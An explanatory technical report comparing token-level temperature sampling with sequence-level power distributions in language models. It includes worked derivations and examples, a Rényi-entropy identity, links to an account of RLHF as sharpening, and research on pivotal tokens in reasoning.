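# Sharpening whole sequences versus sharpening tokens: power distributions, low temperature and models of RLHF

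## Two ways to make a language model more decisive

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Users often want less randomness, because even a good model leaves some probability on odd or careless text, and over a long response the odd choices add up. The usual remedy is to sharpen the model, which means shifting probability from its unlikely responses to its likely ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use "sharpening" for any process that tilts a model towards responses that score higher on some measure of the model's own certainty. The simplest such measure is the probability that the model assigns to the response.

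Sharpening a probability distribution means raising every probability to the same power, greater than one, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This concentrates the distribution on the most likely options, because the power shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. A language model builds a response one token at a time, so one can sharpen either the probabilities of each next token or the probabilities of complete responses. The two procedures generally produce different distributions over responses. This difference bears on a common account of training on human feedback, in which the trained model is a sharpened copy of the original.

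### From next tokens to whole responses

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in the prompt and the tokens written so far, and puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. One special token marks the end of the response. Write y for a complete response consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the last of them the end marker, and leave the prompt unwritten since it stays the same throughout. The probability of the response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

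p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁y₂) · … · p(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Suppose someone asks where the cat is, and the model gives "On" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "the" 0.8, then "mat" 0.3, then the end marker 0.9. The response "On the mat" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108. Longer responses have far smaller probabilities, even when they are sensible. For example, 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Researchers therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Sharpening depends on how probable responses are relative to one another, rather than on their absolute probabilities.

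Sampling follows the same order as the product. The software draws a first token from the model's first distribution, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again to get the next distribution, and repeats until it draws the end marker. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likens each draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. This procedure produces each complete response y with probability exactly p(y). So the unsharpened model, which this report calls the reference model (many papers call it the base model), gives the same distribution whether we treat a response as a chain of token choices or as one choice among all possible responses.

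### Temperature and greedy decoding

The familiar way to sharpen a model's output distribution works one token at a time. The model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Token-level temperature divides every logit by a positive number τ, the temperature, before the softmax.

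This amounts to raising the probabilities to a power. A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus some constant c, and c is the same for every token at that step. Dividing by τ and exponentiating therefore gives p^(1/τ) times e^(c/τ), and the second factor cancels in the division. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the general statement: temperature acts identically on logits and on log-probabilities, so nothing depends on which of them one has. If v is a candidate for the next token, its new probability is

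p_τ(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁)^(1/τ) / Σᵤ p(u | y₁…yₜ₋₁)^(1/τ)

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum underneath is the normaliser, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each step has its own.

At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it, with every token becoming equally likely as τ grows without limit. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro also show that for a single choice, lowering the temperature never increases the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. They trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a classifier's probabilities were underconfident or overconfident. Temperature became a standard control in language generation, and Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature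 Scaling*, point out that many deployed models let users set it. It is attractive partly because it adds only one pass over the vocabulary per token, a negligible amount of computation compared with running the model.

As τ falls towards zero, all the probability moves onto the most probable token, and sampling turns into greedy decoding:

yₜ = the token v with the largest p(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the same prompt always yields the same response, apart from ties. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), greedy decoding works well enough for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output, but tends to produce awkward, repetitive sentences in stories and open conversation.

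### The power distribution

The other way to sharpen acts on complete responses. Take the probability of each whole response, raise it to an exponent α greater than one, and divide by the total:

P_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z_α, where Z_α = Σₛ p(s)^α

This is the power distribution, where s runs over every complete response the model could give. It has a single normaliser, Z_α, for all responses to a given prompt.

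The effect of the power distribution is easiest to see in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, because Z_α cancels. If the reference model makes one response ten times as probable as another, the power distribution with α = 4 makes it ten thousand times as probable, wherever the two responses first differ. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the mode, the single most probable complete response. Similarly, token sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls.

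The power distribution is hard to use directly because nobody can compute Z_α, which is a sum over every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Finding just the mode, the model's most probable response, is also hard. Huang and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every model, even though checking the probability of a given response takes little computation. They describe greedy decoding and low temperature as token-level heuristics for a goal that concerns entire responses. Power sampling, the name for any procedure that draws at least approximately from the power distribution, must work without Z_α and takes much more computation than adjusting a temperature.

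Interest in power sampling grew after Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that approximate power sampling from untuned models came close to reinforcement learning on several reasoning benchmarks and beat it on some. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute their explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They argue that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that most of the gain comes from simply selecting high-probability responses. Both papers use the same definition of the power distribution.

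### One choice, and then many

The two operations give the same result when there is only one token to choose. Suppose a prompt allows exactly three responses, each a single token that is always followed by the end marker. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

The power distribution with α = 2 squares the three probabilities, giving 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and divides each by their sum, 0.345. A temperature of τ = 1/2 divides the logarithms of the probabilities, about −0.916, −1.050 and −1.386, by one half, which doubles them. Exponentiating the results gives the same three squares, and the softmax divides them by the same sum. The end marker has probability one, so it makes no difference, because one raised to any power is one.

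| Response | Reference model | α = 2 or τ = 1/2 | α = 4 or τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.088 |

The match is exact for any α as long as τ = 1/α. B's probability rises slightly at α = 2 but falls at α = 4, because mild sharpening can make a middling option more likely even when stronger sharpening makes it less likely.

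Low temperature and the power distribution agree for a single token, but applying low temperature at every token does not generally give the power distribution over whole responses. Karan and Du call the belief that it does "a common misconception". The mistake is understandable because the power of a product is the product of the powers, so raising each factor in the chain rule to α and multiplying does give p(y)^α.

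It leaves out the rescaling. *Power-SMC* (2026), which proposes one of the faster power samplers, explains that temperature sampling normalises at each token, while the power distribution is normalised only once, over complete sequences. This difference would not matter if the product of the per-token normalisers were the same for every response, but *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) observes that the normalisers depend on the tokens already written. Working out how large the resulting discrepancy is, and which responses it favours, requires a derivation.

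The distinction between the two methods predates the current interest in power sampling. Shih and colleagues drew it in 2023, calling the per-token method "myopic" temperature scaling and the sequence-level one "long horizon" temperature scaling. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses the terms local and global annealing for the same two operations.

### Human feedback and the claim of a sharpened copy

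Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model to people's preferences. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements by giving each response y a score r(y), and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Pursuing the score alone goes wrong easily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of unstable training and undesirable behaviour, especially where the reward model is imperfect, and describes the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The tuned policy π, meaning the tuned model seen as a distribution over responses, is the one that maximises

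E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p), where KL(π ‖ p) = Σₛ π(s) · log(π(s) / p(s))

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and p are identical and grows as π puts probability where p has little. For the table above, the divergence from the reference model is about 0.015 at α = 2 and 0.104 at α = 4. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. In RLHF the reference model has typically already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, so a "copy" of the reference model need not be a copy of the raw pretrained model.

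Nothing in this objective mentions sharpening. It enters through an assumption about the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, so that a reward model fitted to their choices pays a bonus for typicality on top of real quality. If the bonus is λ times log p(y), the analysis in *Verbalized Sampling* gives a tuned policy of the form

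π(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(r_true(y) / β), with α = 1 + λ/β

where r_true is the reward for real quality and ∝ means "proportional to". (The paper writes γ for the exponent and α for the typicality weight.) Whenever λ is positive the exponent exceeds one. Among responses of equal true quality the second factor is constant, and what remains is the reference model raised to a power. The derivation comes later, as does the question of whether real tuned models fit the formula.

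The paper remarks that this "behaves like temperature scaling", but p(y) in the formula is the probability of a complete response, so the exponent sharpens the distribution over complete responses, while the temperature setting acts on one token at a time. For one-token responses, running the reference model at τ = 1/α imitates the tuned policy, at least among equally good responses, and running the tuned model at a temperature of α undoes the sharpening. Neither result follows from the formula for longer responses.

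A difference between a tuned model's output and low-temperature output from its reference model does not refute the claim that the tuned model is a sharpened copy, because that claim does not imply that the two would match. Karan and Du took the sequence-level reading in their work on reasoning models. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model, it should be possible to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it without any training. They wrote it down as the power distribution.

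## The exact difference between the two distributions

The two operations can give different distributions once a response has two tokens. Suppose every response is two tokens followed by an end marker, which has probability 1 at that point. The first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one token can follow A, so the response A1 has probability 0.4. Two tokens can follow B, each with probability 0.5, so the responses B1 and B2 each have probability 0.3. The most probable response is therefore A1, even though B is the more probable first token.

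The original model starts with A 40% of the time. Sharpening it with the power distribution at α = 4 raises this to about 61%, while temperature sampling at the matching τ = 1/4 lowers it to about 16%.

### One normaliser, or one at every step

Write w for the tokens written so far. At temperature τ = 1/α, the probability of the next token v is p(v | w)^α / z(w), where

z(w) = Σᵤ p(u | w)^α

is the normaliser for that step. Multiplying these fractions over all the tokens of a response gives the temperature distribution over complete responses, with p(y)^α on top and a product of normalisers underneath:

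T_α(y) = p(y)^α / [z(∅) · z(y₁) · z(y₁y₂) · … · z(y₁…yₙ₋₁)]

Here ∅ is the empty prefix, before the model has written anything. The power distribution, P_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z_α, has the same numerator, but its denominator does not depend on the response y.

In the example, z(∅) = 0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴ = 0.1552 at the first step for all three responses. At the second step, z is 1 after A, because only one token is possible, and 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 after B.

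| Response | p(y) | p(y)⁴ | Product of step normalisers | Power distribution, α = 4 | Temperature, τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.0256 | 0.1552 × 1 = 0.1552 | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.1552 × 0.125 = 0.0194 | 0.194 | 0.418 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.1552 × 0.125 = 0.0194 | 0.194 | 0.418 |

Low temperature has made the model's most probable response its least probable one. The power distribution cannot do this, because it always preserves the probability ranking of complete responses. Temperature instead preserves the ranking of tokens at each step, and in this example the two rankings conflict.

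The reversal comes from the second step. Raising B's two follow-up probabilities to the fourth power leaves only an eighth of their total, and dividing by z = 0.125 restores that total to one. B1 and B2 therefore gain a factor of eight that A1 does not, since A1 lost nothing at that step. In general, as *Power-SMC* explains, z(w) is large when the model is confident about the next token and small when it is uncertain. Dividing by it at every step compensates a response for each uncertain step on its path. The power distribution gives no such compensation. (Some power samplers generate text at low temperature and use the product of normalisers to correct the result.)

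The ratio P_α(y) / T_α(y) is the product of the response's normalisers, divided by Z_α. Z_α is also the average of that product over responses drawn at the low temperature. So the power distribution gives a response more probability than temperature sampling does exactly when the response's product is above this average. For A1 the ratio is 0.1552 / 0.0418, or about 3.7, and for B1 and B2 it is about 0.46.

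For a whole-number exponent, repeated draws give a more concrete picture. To sample from the power distribution with α = 4, one could draw four complete responses from the reference model, keep the result if all four are identical, and otherwise discard them all and start again. All four equal y with probability p(y)⁴, so the responses that survive follow the power distribution. To sample at τ = 1/4, one could draw four candidates for the next token, redraw until all four match, write that token down and move on to the next. In the example, four draws agree on B as the first token about five times as often as they agree on A. But four complete responses that start with B must also agree on the second token, which happens one time in eight. The token-by-token procedure just redraws the second token until it gets a match, so disagreement there costs B nothing. (Neither procedure is practical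 for long responses, the first hopelessly so.)

### A sum of powers against a power of a sum

Although the power distribution applies to complete responses, it implies a probability for each next token. To find it, add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with w followed by v. With c running over every possible continuation after v, and leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one,

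P_α(v | w) ∝ Σ_c p(w v c)^α

T_α(v | w) ∝ (Σ_c p(w v c))^α

The second line restates the temperature formula, since the reference model's probability for a token is the total probability of all continuations that start with it. Karan and Du call the first expression a "sum of exponents" and the second an "exponent of sums". Both give A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, because only one continuation starts with A. For B, the sum of powers is 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 and the power of the sum is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296.

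When α exceeds one, the sum of powers is never larger than the power of the sum, and the two are equal only when there is a single continuation. If a token's probability is divided evenly among K continuations, its weight under the power distribution falls by a factor of K^(α−1), which is 8 when K = 2 and α = 4. Its weight under low-temperature sampling stays the same.

The chain rule separates the token's own probability from the effect of what follows it. Each p(w v c) equals p(w) · p(v | w) · p(c | w v), and p(w) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels. This leaves

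P_α(v | w) = p(v | w)^α · C(v) / Σᵤ p(u | w)^α · C(u), where C(v) = Σ_c p(c | w v)^α

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula and uses it to build a sampler. Without the factors C, it is the temperature formula, so C(v) is the whole difference between the two distributions at a given step. C(v) equals 1 when the continuation is certain and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes less certain what will follow. Ji and colleagues also write C(v) as the mean of p(c | w v)^(α−1) over continuations c drawn from the reference model.

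Temperature sampling needs only p(v | w), which one run of the model gives for every token in the vocabulary. That run does not give C(v), which depends on every continuation of every candidate.

Adjusting the temperature cannot make up for the missing factor. Temperature never reorders the next tokens, so no setting can make A more likely than B in the example, even if the temperature changes from step to step. The power distribution with α = 4 does make A more likely than B.

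### The Rényi entropy of the continuations

The factor C(v) measures how concentrated the continuations are, and Rényi entropy puts the same information on a more convenient scale. For a distribution q and an order α other than 1, it is

H_α(q) = log(Σ q^α) / (1 − α)

For every order α, the Rényi entropy H_α is zero when one outcome is certain and log K when there are K equally likely outcomes. As α approaches 1, it approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy. Its exponential, exp(H_α), is an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 for two equally likely continuations and between 1 and 2 for two unequal ones.

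Now compare two candidate next tokens, a and b, and write H_a and H_b for the Rényi entropies of order α of their continuations. The odds of a over b are

- under the power distribution, p(a | w)^α · C(a) / [p(b | w)^α · C(b)]
- under temperature, p(a | w)^α / p(b | w)^α

Dividing the first by the second cancels the tokens' own probabilities and leaves C(a) / C(b). Rearranging the definition of Rényi entropy gives C(a) = exp((1 − α)H_a), and likewise for b. So

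(odds under the power distribution) / (odds under temperature) = exp((1 − α)(H_a − H_b))

This identity is Proposition 1 of *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026). Karan and Du had worked out the difference for two extreme kinds of token, and the identity extends this to any two candidates with nonzero probability. Since 1 − α is negative, the token with the less certain continuation has lower odds against the other token under the power distribution than under low temperature.

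In the example, the odds of A over B are 0.0256 / 0.0162, or 1.58, under the power distribution and 0.0256 / 0.1296, or 0.198, under temperature. The first is 8 times the second. The formula gives the same factor. A has one continuation, so H_A = 0. B has two equally likely ones, so H_B = log 2, and exp(−3 × (0 − log 2)) = 2³ = 8. The correction is the ratio of B's effective number of continuations to A's, raised to the power α − 1.

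The correction can be enormous for long continuations. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain rule that expresses the Rényi entropy of a complete sequence as a sum of contributions from its steps. Each contribution is a kind of average of the next-token entropies over the prefixes the model might have written by then, so small differences per token accumulate. Suppose that for 200 tokens, every next-token distribution after b has a Rényi entropy 0.05 higher than every one after a. The total difference is 10, and at α = 4 the odds differ by a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion. These numbers are invented, but they show that two distributions with the same exponent can be very different.

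Rényi entropy also ties the next-token comparison back to the formulas for complete responses. The logarithm of each step's normaliser z(w) is (1 − α) times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution at that step, and log Z_α is (1 − α) times the Rényi entropy of the model's whole distribution over responses. Hence

P_α(y) / T_α(y) = exp((1 − α)(sum of next-token entropies along y − entropy of the whole distribution))

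At α = 4, the next-token entropies add up to 0.62 along A1 and 1.31 along B1 or B2. The entropy of the whole distribution is 1.06. A1's total is below 1.06, and A1 gains probability in the switch to the power distribution, while B1 and B2 have totals above 1.06 and lose probability.

### Concentration matters more than the number of continuations

Karan and Du say that the power distribution gives more weight to tokens with "few but high likelihood future paths", whereas low temperature gives more weight to tokens with several less likely ones. This fits the A and B example, but the number of paths does not reliably predict which tokens gain weight. Suppose token a has two equally likely continuations. Token b has ten, one with probability 0.7 and nine that share the remaining 0.3 equally.

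Token b's continuations have higher Shannon entropy than a's, at 1.27 against 0.69. At α = 2 the two tokens tie, because the sums of their squared continuation probabilities, 0.5² + 0.5² for a and 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² for b, both equal 0.5. At α = 4 the sums of fourth powers are 0.125 for a and about 0.240 for b, so moving from temperature to the power distribution nearly doubles the odds of b, even though b has ten continuations. A higher exponent gives more weight to the most probable continuation and less to the number of unlikely ones.

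If the most probable continuation has probability m, then for α above 1 the Rényi entropy lies between −log m and α/(α − 1) times −log m. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use a bound of this kind for next-token distributions. At α = 4, the upper limit is a third above the lower one, so m largely determines the Rényi entropy. An average measure of uncertainty, such as the Shannon entropy, can therefore wrongly predict which way the power distribution will move a token's probability.

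Published examples show both the reversal and a milder version of the difference. Karan and Du show the reversal with two-token responses, where ab has probability 0.40 and ba and bb have 0.25 each. With α = 2, the weights for starting with a and b are 0.160 and 0.125 under the power distribution, and 0.160 and 0.250 under low temperature. The stated probabilities add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but dividing each by 0.90 scales all four weights equally, so the ordering does not change. The power distribution starts with a about 56% of the time, and low temperature about 39%.

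*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both methods make the same first token more likely. The model starts with *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, it writes a second *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b*, both tokens are equally likely. At α = 2, the chance of starting with *b* falls from 0.40 to 0.213 under the power distribution and to 0.308 under temperature. The continuations after *a* are more concentrated than those after *b* but not certain, so the odds of *a* over *b* are higher under the power distribution by a factor of only (0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.82 / 0.50 = 1.64.

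### When the two agree

At a given step, the two distributions assign the same next-token probabilities exactly when C(v) is the same for every possible next token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition. Equivalently, the continuations have the same Rényi entropy of order α after every possible next token. The continuations themselves can still differ in content and quality.

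One-token answers satisfy the condition because nothing uncertain follows any of the candidates. Ji and colleagues point out that the same holds for the last token of a longer response with a fixed length. In the example, both distributions give B1 and B2 equal probability after B. The complete responses still have different probabilities under the two distributions because B itself does.

When the length can vary, a token's position in the finished text does not determine whether the two distributions give it the same probability. Nothing follows the end marker, so its continuation is certain, but the tokens it competes with may have many possible continuations. In that case, the power distribution gives stopping a higher probability than token-level sharpening does.

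The two distributions agree on complete responses only if the condition holds at every step the model can reach. Some simple models satisfy it, such as one that writes a four-digit code by choosing each digit independently, with some digits more likely than others. Whichever digit comes first, the probabilities for the rest are the same, so sharpening each digit gives the same result as sharpening the complete code. In their proof, Karan and Du describe the two next-token distributions as "distinct at each timestep", which isn't true of every model and position. Their conclusion still holds for language models in general, because text usually depends on what came before it, and there is no reason for every possible next word to leave exactly the same amount of uncertainty.

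Where the condition fails, a high temperature cannot undo sequence-level sharpening either. In the example, the power distribution with exponent 4 starts with A 61% of the time. Sampling from it token by token at τ = 4 raises each next-token probability to the power 1/4, but the result still starts with A about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for the reference model. Recovering the reference model requires raising the probabilities of complete responses to the power 1/4 and normalising once.

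### What happens as the exponent grows

In the A and B example, the odds of A over B are (4/3)^α / 2 under the power distribution and (2/3)^α under temperature sampling. The first rises with α and the second falls, so stronger sharpening widens the gap.

| α | τ | Chance of A, power distribution | Chance of A, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.308 |
| 2.41 | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.273 |
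| 4 | 0.25 | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.833 | 0.038 |

The power distribution makes A a more likely first token than B only when (4/3)^α exceeds 2, which requires α above log 2 / log(4/3), or about 2.41. Below that, B's two responses together are still more probable than A1. A1 is the most probable single response at every exponent in the table, and its share rises as soon as α passes 1.

Tomihari and Sato prove that the power distribution converges on the mode, the most probable response, as α grows. They divide the numerator and denominator of P_α(y) by m^α, where m is the mode's probability. The mode then has weight 1, and every other response has weight (p(y)/m)^α, which shrinks to zero because p(y)/m is below one. If several responses tie for the highest probability, they split the probability equally in the limit.

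The same argument, applied at each step, shows that temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero. Greedy decoding chooses the token whose continuations have the largest total probability, while the limit of the power distribution chooses the token that begins the most probable completion. In the example, greedy decoding chooses B and then produces either B1 or B2, which are tied at probability 0.3 under the original model. The limit of the power distribution produces A1, which has probability 0.4, so the two limits have no response in common.

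The limits coincide whenever the greedy path leads to the mode. In the example from *Sharpen Without Search*, aa is both the greedy choice and the most probable response. The two methods agree there at α = 1, differ at moderate exponents, and converge again as α grows without limit.

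## How token-level sharpening can lead to poor continuations

A token can be likely even when every complete response that begins with it is unlikely. Suppose a model is asked when the Battle of Hastings took place. It writes "1066" and stops 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, it begins with "The" and goes on to one of hundreds of sentences that give the same year, each with at most a 2% chance overall. "The" is the more likely first token, but "1066" is by far the most likely complete response.

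In this case "The" is a locally likely but globally poor choice. Its total probability is high only because it sums the probabilities of many continuations that are each unlikely. The choice is poor in the sense that the complete responses are improbable; the longer sentences are just as correct. Low temperature makes "The" even more likely. This does little harm in a history question, but it could matter more in mathematics, where one early token can determine whether the rest of the solution succeeds.

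### Pivotal tokens and critical windows

To measure how much a token matters, researchers have the model finish the response many times from just after that token. The fraction of completions that reach the right answer estimates the success probability at that point. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that, among responses that end correctly, the success probability rises on average as tokens accumulate, though the rise need not be smooth. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, calls tokens pivotal when the success probability changes sharply at them. The model's developers found these tokens by repeatedly subdividing solutions, then trained the model to prefer single tokens that raised the success probability over ones that lowered it.

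*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. The problem requires the sum of the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. The model wrote 2 × 2 × 7 and then a second 7 where it needed a 3. Before the second 7, it could still reach the correct answer of 25. Most continuations after the second 7 failed, and this one ended with 22.

*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looks for the first token in a wrong solution after which sampled continuations stop succeeding. This token often differs from the one that human annotators marked as the error. A model can sometimes recover from a damaging token. In a solution by Qwen3-4B, Ko and colleagues saw the success probability fall from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rise to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic.

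A critical window is a short stretch of text in which the model settles some feature of its output, such as the answer to a problem or the animal in a story. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, detect these windows by cutting off the end of a response, having the model regenerate it, and checking whether the feature survives. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence with either "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance of getting the original word again jumped exactly where the text first revealed that word. Windows can also span many tokens. Li and colleagues analyse an imaginary problem solver that steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ in its strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in its weak mode. The text reveals which mode the solver is in after on the order of 1/Δ² steps, however long the solution is.

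Karan and Du connect this research to the power distribution by describing tokens that "trap outputs in low likelihood individual futures" as examples of pivotal tokens. But the Phi-4 definition concerns the chance of a correct answer, whereas theirs concerns the probability of the continuations. A token can lead to improbable continuations without reducing the chance of a correct answer, and vice versa.

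### When the two methods favour opposite tokens

In an appendix, Karan and Du prove exactly when the two methods disagree in a simplified case. Token a has a single possible continuation, which makes it what they call a positive pivotal token. Token b, a negative pivotal token, has N equally likely continuations. Write p(a) and p(b) for the two tokens' probabilities under the reference model. The power distribution favours a while low temperature favours b whenever

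p(b) / N^(1−1/α) < p(a) < p(b)

Low temperature favours b when the right-hand inequality holds. The power distribution favours a when the left-hand one holds, because splitting b's probability evenly among N continuations divides b's weight by N^(α−1). With α = 4 and N = 10,000, the power distribution favours a even when a is 999 times less likely than b under the reference model.

Karan and Du sum up the result by saying that power sampling favours a if its continuation is more probable than any individual continuation of b. This is too strong. With the same numbers, a leads to the most probable response once p(a) exceeds p(b)/10,000, but it outweighs b only above p(b)/1,000. Between those values, b's many responses still have more weight together than a's single one. (Their theorem is unaffected, since its condition excludes these cases.)

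Real tokens rarely have exactly one continuation or continuations that are all equally likely. The Rényi identity extends the result to any pair of tokens a and b by replacing N with b's effective number of continuations divided by a's.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Cutting at Decision Points*, use the same kind of example to show how far apart the two distributions can be. Their reference model writes two tokens and starts with b R times as often as with a. Again a has one continuation and b has N equally likely ones. The chance of starting with a is then

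- 1 / (1 + R^α) at the matching low temperature
- 1 / (1 + R^α / N^(α−1)) under the power distribution

A large R brings the chance of starting with token a at low temperature close to zero. With R fixed, a large enough N brings the chance under the power distribution close to one. With R = 4, N = 40 and α = 4, the chance of starting with token a is 20% under the reference model, 0.4% at low temperature and 99.6% under the power distribution.

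Zhou and colleagues measure the gap between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For every α above 1 and every positive ε, they construct a model for which the distance is at least 1 − ε, so no bound below 1 holds for all models. These examples don't show how often large gaps occur in ordinary text, because Zhou and colleagues chose the probabilities to make the gap as large as possible.

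Milder sharpening also requires many more continuations. At α = 1.1, moving the chance of *a* from 1% under low temperature to 99% under the power distribution takes about 10^40 continuations. No vocabulary has that many second tokens, but a vocabulary of 100,000 allows that many sequences of eight tokens.

### How length widens the gap

These hypothetical numbers illustrate how quickly the gap grows as continuations get longer. Suppose that tokens a and b each lead to 100 further tokens, all chosen independently, and that the order-4 Rényi entropy is 0.3 nats per token after a and 0.5 after b (a nat is the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms). Neither continuation is especially erratic, since a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an order-4 entropy of about 0.3 nats, and a 68–32 choice has about 0.5.

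Because the tokens are independent, their entropies add up to 30 nats after a and 50 after b. At α = 4, the odds of a over b are therefore e^(3 × 20) = e^60, or about 10^26, times as high under the power distribution as under low temperature. The table gives this factor for several lengths. It also gives how many times more likely b must be than a under the reference model for the power distribution to give them equal weight.

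| Tokens in each continuation | Difference in odds | b's lead needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 400 times | 4.5 times |
| 50 | 10^13 times | 1,800 times |
| 100 | 10^26 times | 3.3 million times |

When continuations are 100 tokens long, an ordinary preference for b over a is negligible by comparison. If the reference model gives b 60% and a 40%, samples from the power distribution almost never start with b, while low-temperature samples start with it 84% of the time.

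Real continuations are not independent in this way, and two different openings may soon lead to similar text. If a solution can begin with "First" or "To start" and continues the same way after either, the entropies differ only until the two versions converge, and the factor stops growing there. Length also matters, because the comparison depends on total entropy. Sixty tokens at 0.5 nats each total 30 nats, as do 100 tokens at 0.3 nats each, so a short continuation can have the same total entropy as a longer, more predictable one.

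### What "planning ahead" means

Karan and Du write that power sampling has "an implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens", and Zhou and colleagues call this bias "planning ahead". This is planning only in the narrow sense that a token's weight under the power distribution depends partly on how concentrated its continuations are, while low temperature uses only their total probability.

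Planning usually also involves a goal and some judgement about whether a step will help to reach it, and the power distribution has neither. Its formula contains only the reference model's probabilities and the exponent, so it would be the same if the answer key for the prime-factor problem listed 22 instead of 25. A token that predictably leads to one wrong continuation gets as much weight as an equally likely token that leads just as predictably to the right answer. In the Hastings example, "The" loses weight even though every sentence it begins is correct.

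This kind of look-ahead improves reasoning only to the extent that concentrated continuations tend to be correct. They might be, because the rest of a calculation may be nearly forced after a sound first step, whereas a wrong turn may leave the model with many equally doubtful ways to continue. But a common misconception could make a wrong continuation very predictable. Karan and Du caution that the most likely response is not necessarily the best one for reasoning.

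### How often one token decides an answer

Li and colleagues looked for critical windows in responses from three models to 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each response at several points and had the model complete it 100 times from each point. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts in 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3-7B and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B. These jumps can span many tokens, though, and they show when a model commits to an answer, which may be right or wrong.

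Ko and colleagues had seven models with up to 8 billion parameters write one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems. After every token, they sampled 64 continuations to estimate the probability of reaching the correct answer. They called a token a cliff token if this probability fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, which in practice required an estimated drop of at least 0.18. They found 709 cliff tokens in the 1,610 solutions. About 22% of the solutions had at least one, and 32.4% of those still reached the correct answer.

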